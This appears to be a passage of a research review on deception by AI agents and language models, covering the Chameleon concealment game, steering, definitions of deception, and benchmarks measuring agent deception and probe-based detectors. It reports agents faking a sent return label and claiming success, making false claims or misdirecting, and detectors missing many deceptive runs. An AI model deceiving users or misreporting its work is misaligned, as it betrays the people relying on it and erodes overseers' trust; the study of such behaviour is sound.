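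The ambiguity method of Liu and colleagues did well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive routes. But its routes hardly varied, and the observer soon learned to recognise them. An agent that adjusted its policy after every trip also did worse over time, because the observer had already changed by the time each adjustment took effect. Cao and colleagues sustained the deception with an agent that also learns how the observer tends to change. Its routes became more varied and somewhat longer. When the researchers added pirates who chase the agent using the observer's guesses, even this agent was caught more often as the observer gained experience, though less often than the others.

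These conditions help both sides, because the observer always learns the true goal and the agent always learns the observer's guess, which a real adversary would be unlikely to reveal. Cao and colleagues did not test Savas and colleagues' method, but a planner that sends the agent along the same deceptive route every day would probably have the same weakness. Savas and colleagues note that an observer who meets the agent repeatedly can base the prior probabilities on past trips. If the agent usually goes to the same place, such an observer will suspect that place before the agent moves.

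## Experiments with language models and the bearing on AI deception

In the earlier experiments, observers watched where an agent went. A language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can also reveal what it is meant to hide through the text it generates. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had language models play a party game called The Chameleon to test how well the models control what they reveal.

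### The Chameleon game

The players see a category, such as fast-food chains, and a list of 16 words that belong to it. One word is the secret. Every player knows the secret except the chameleon, and the other players do not know who the chameleon is. Each player in turn says a single word related to the secret, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the players vote for someone else, or if it guesses the secret after being caught.

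The informed players have to recognise one another without telling the chameleon too much. In one game the secret was Burger King, and they said "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty". Saying "Whopper" proves that a player has seen the secret, but it also reveals the secret to the chameleon.

Karabag and colleagues proved that the informed players do badly if their answers reveal either very little or a lot about the secret. They assumed that the informed players agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows it. They again measured concealment by the KL divergence, this time between the distributions of answers a player would give for two different secrets. If the divergence is low for every pair of secrets, the chameleon learns little but can easily imitate the answers, so the informed players' chance of winning is hardly better than one divided by the number of players. If the answers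 for different secrets differ clearly, the chameleon can work out the secret, and the informed players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. For four players and 16 words, the upper bound on this chance is loose. It falls below 100 per cent only if the answer distributions for any two secrets overlap by less than about 30 per cent.

A better strategy reveals the secret gradually. With four players and 15 words, the first player names 12 words that include the secret, the next names 9 of those, and the last two name 6 and 3. The chameleon has to name a set without knowing the secret, so it may leave the secret out and expose itself. If it does, any informed players who come later reveal nothing more. This strategy wins at least 33 per cent of games, but it relies on a code that players limited to one ordinary word could only approximate.

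Players can also do fairly well by giving uninformative answers. If their answers never depend on the secret and they all vote for the first player, they catch the chameleon in a quarter of games. The chameleon then guesses the secret wrong 15 times out of 16, so the other players win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23 per cent, of games.

### How the models played

Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games for each pairing of models. The three informed players were always copies of one model. The chameleon was either another copy of that model or OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025), which the researchers ran at a low reasoning setting. The players voted simultaneously, without the discussion that the board game allows. The table shows the games in which all four players were the same model.

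| Model | Games in which the players caught the chameleon | Correct guesses by a caught chameleon | Games won by the informed players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

Every model caught the chameleon more often than chance but won less often than players who said nothing informative (23 per cent). GPT-5 won no games because the chameleon always guessed the secret. The researchers discarded 16 of the 100 GPT-5 games, mostly because the model's reasoning ran too long, but no wins in 84 games is still far below 23 per cent.

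GPT-4.1 guessed the secret about 85 per cent of the time from the first informed player's word alone, compared with about 95 per cent after seeing all three informed players' words. Later players gave away less. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models may have noticed their mistake and changed strategy, though a later player could also have been following the earlier clues.

GPT-5's informed players faced the strongest chameleon, so the ranking in the table doesn't show that GPT-5 was the worst at keeping secrets. GPT-4o players caught a GPT-4o chameleon in 66 per cent of games but a GPT-5 chameleon in only 43 per cent. Llama players caught GPT-5 in 29 per cent of games and Qwen players in 23 per cent, about as often as random voting would. GPT-5 was therefore good at the deceptive role, which requires blending in and working out what others know.

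### Making the models conceal more

An instruction to be as cryptic as possible cut the Llama chameleon's correct guesses from 86 to 68 per cent, but the informed players also caught the chameleon half as often, and their wins rose only from 6 to 7 per cent.

Karabag and colleagues then made Llama's clues vaguer by changing the model's internal state, a technique called steering. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers while Llama followed instructions to be fairly cryptic, and again while it followed instructions to be fairly revealing, and took the difference between the two averages. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's internal state as it chose a word. For Machu Picchu, the players had said "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru" before steering, and said "Mountain", "Fog" and "Terrain" after it.

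Steering cut the Llama chameleon's correct guesses from 86 to 48 per cent and raised the informed players' wins from 6 to 11 per cent. The drop in correct guesses is probably real, although it rests on only about 20 steered games in which the players caught the chameleon. The rise in wins could easily be due to chance. Steered Llama players caught the chameleon in 21 per cent of games, slightly less than random voting would achieve, so they had mostly gone from revealing too much to revealing too little. Steering worked better on Qwen. Its chameleon's correct guesses fell from 71 to 56 per cent, while its players caught the chameleon as often as before and their wins rose from 11 to 18 per cent.

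Karabag and colleagues hypothesise that models can conceal information but underestimate how much others can infer. Without instructions, Llama's internal state resembled its state when told to reveal a medium amount, about 6 on a scale of 10, which fits the hypothesis. The model gave vaguer clues after steering, but that doesn't show that it had a strategy for using them.

The 23 per cent benchmark may be unfair because it requires an agreement before the game, which the rules don't provide for. Karabag and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that without some shared strategy the players could do anything, leaving little to analyse, and that even perfectly rational players might not settle on the same strategy. They add that copies of one model have the same knowledge and reasoning, which is similar to sharing a strategy.

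The reply is only partly convincing, because the prompt did not tell the players that the others were copies. But players could reach the benchmark with less agreement than the objection suggests. If they all gave uninformative clues and then voted at random, they would also catch the chameleon a quarter of the time. They would only have to agree to give such clues, although a player who tried this alone would look like the chameleon.

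### Newer tests of concealment

The Chameleon study had no human players for comparison. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) added them in a simplified version of the game with a single message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick the message out from five decoys, while a chameleon tries to guess the secret from it. The score is high only if the message helps the ally and not the chameleon. If the secret is "hat", a good message is "rabbit". People scored 59 out of 100, compared with 21 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best model score was 41, from the much smaller Gemma 3 27B after it rewrote its first message to be more indirect.

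Older language models played the ally and the chameleon in the scoring, and when guessing the secret they agreed with the most common human answer only two-thirds of the time. This disagreement probably doesn't explain the gap between people and the tested models, because the gap is so large. But the tested models date from early 2026 or before, so their scores may not describe the strongest models now available.

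Training can make a language model less likely to give away a secret outright. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on winning players' turns from three games with hidden roles, then tested it on another, The Chameleon. Its players who knew the secret word said it in 90 per cent of their clues before the training and 28 per cent afterwards. Further training that rewarded only winning undid some of the improvement.

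### Rival definitions of deception

Players of The Chameleon don't have to say anything false. Karabag and colleagues contrast the game with research on lying, since an informed player who gives a false clue will look like the chameleon. They conclude that models need to learn to conceal information "without deliberately misleading". Whether concealing information counts as deception depends on the definition of deception.

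Topcu's earlier models measure either how close the agent's behaviour stays to what a supervisor expects, or how wrong or uncertain an onlooker is about the agent's goal. Neither measure depends on whether the observer loses anything.

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, make the listener's loss central. They define the degree of deception as the listener's regret:

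regret = expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward after hearing the speaker.

Their printed formula reverses the two terms, but they call a speaker deceptive when the regret is positive, which requires the order used here. Suppose a house has a serious fault, and a buyer who knew nothing about the house would have stayed at home, for a reward of 0. The seller truthfully praises the kitchen, and the buyer wastes an afternoon on a viewing, for a reward of −2. The regret is 2, so the seller has deceived the buyer without saying anything false. A false statement that leaves the listener better off has negative regret and counts as altruistic.

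The reward can also include the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. Without this term, the regret is zero when a passer-by wrongly guesses where a delivery drone is going, because the passer-by loses nothing else by being wrong.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in conversations about buying a house, conversations about nutrition, and conversations between colleagues. For the house conversations, the ratings correlated at 0.34 with the listener's lost reward and 0.67 with the harm to the listener's beliefs. Combining the two measures, with the combination fitted to the ratings, raised the correlation to 0.70. Beliefs also mattered more than lost reward in the other conversations, which favours a definition of deception based on what the observer believes. But the combined measure reached only 0.37 for nutrition, so it leaves much of what people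 consider deceptive unexplained.

Other definitions depend on the deceiver's state of mind. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts so that someone believes something the model considers false. To apply this definition, researchers have to find out what the model believes, and asking it may not be enough. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a model's internal state during several games. In The Chameleon, these classifiers identified the chameleon more accurately than the model did when asked. Sobotka and colleagues call what the classifiers recover an internal belief, but note that it need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

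In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that a misleading output does not show that anything inside the system aimed to mislead. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny having done so a quarter of the time, although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone.

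A better test is to change what the recipient knows and see whether the model's preference changes. Shkolnikov had two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play a trading system that had acted on a secret tip and then had to report to a manager. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, shrinking to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen with negative wording.

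Topcu's planners would usually pass this test because their designers included a model of the observer in the calculation. If the supervisor expects a different route, the best deceptive policy changes too. The mechanism is explicit in these models, whereas researchers studying a language model have to infer it from experiments.

### How often current agents deceive

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure only behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications, and added pressures such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem, while another created a text file with the original filename and reported that it had sent the label.

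Gemini 3.8 Flash, itself one of the nine language models, judged the runs for deception. Among the runs on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 25 per cent deceptive for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. It gave no clear verdict on 15 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, so that model's true rate could be higher.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) got very different results in *Trilemma*, which simulated a workplace where personal agents divide up tasks for their employees. Two employees privately refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed them, but one of them must. When others ask for reasons, an agent cannot be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the preferred task all at once.

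Nobody told the agents to deceive. Of 135 agents that ran on models with publicly available weights and tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected by giving a true consideration as if it were the real reason. Of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5, which had no deceptive runs in AgentDecept, 4 made false claims and 11 misdirected.

The results come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. Together, the two benchmarks show that a single figure for how often a model deceives would mean little, because the rate depends on the situation and on whether selecting true facts to mislead counts as deception.

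Instructions to keep secrets worked much better here than in The Chameleon. The share of agents that revealed the employee's preference fell from 71 per cent with no such instruction to 1 per cent with a strong one. An agent can obey by avoiding the subject, whereas a Chameleon player has to hint at the secret without revealing it. But the share of agents that did nothing deceptive also fell, from 38 to 21 per cent. In a smaller comparison, adding an instruction never to lie did not reduce false claims.

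### What the earlier models add

Topcu's models entered the AI safety literature as a special case of AI deception. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects: a system sends a signal, the recipient forms a false belief and acts on it, and the system benefits or could benefit. The survey describes a deceptive MDP whose reward, as in Ornik and Topcu's model, depends on the observer's beliefs, and it cites work by Savas and colleagues among the examples. It calls this programmed deception, because the designer includes deception in the objective, and contrasts it with emergent deception, which arises without anyone asking for it.

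When deception is programmed, as in the supervisor model, one can calculate the least evidence a deceptive agent must leave per trip, and so roughly how many trips the supervisor has to watch. Detectors for language models have no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal state as it processed records of other agents' runs. At a setting that raised false alarms on 2 per cent of honest turns, the classifier for false claims caught 57 per cent of the runs that contained them. An average run in the benchmark lasts 16 turns, so if false alarms are independent, more than a quarter of honest runs of that length would trigger at least one. When the false-alarm rate was 1 per cent of honest turns, the classifier caught only 19 per cent of the runs with false claims.

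Applying the supervisor's calculation to language models would require a reference policy for honest reports. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, so one could compare a suspect model with a trusted one. But two honest models can word the same report very differently, so a large divergence would not prove deception. The supervisor model avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor knows how a compliant agent behaves.

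The models also take the deceptive goal as given. They show how an agent that wants to reach the yard should hide that goal, but not whether training would produce an agent with such a goal. He and colleagues came closer to testing this by rewarding language models only for winning games in which some players have to hide their role. With training, those players stated known falsehoods less often (8 per cent of the time, down from 13) but accused players they knew to be innocent more often (34 per cent, up from 22). In separate conversations that gave the model a reason to hide bad news, longer training of this kind reduced outright lies from 47 to 31 per cent but raised concealment and evasion from 27 to 45 per cent.

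Training therefore changed how the model deceived, even outside the games. This doesn't show that a deceptive goal arose by itself, since the rules rewarded hidden players for misleading the others. Shkolnikov's experiment similarly could not identify where a deceptive strategy came from. The models concealed the tip much less often when given only a reason to hide it than when also told how, with a gap of 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even when a model concealed the tip without being told how, it could have learned the strategy from its training data.
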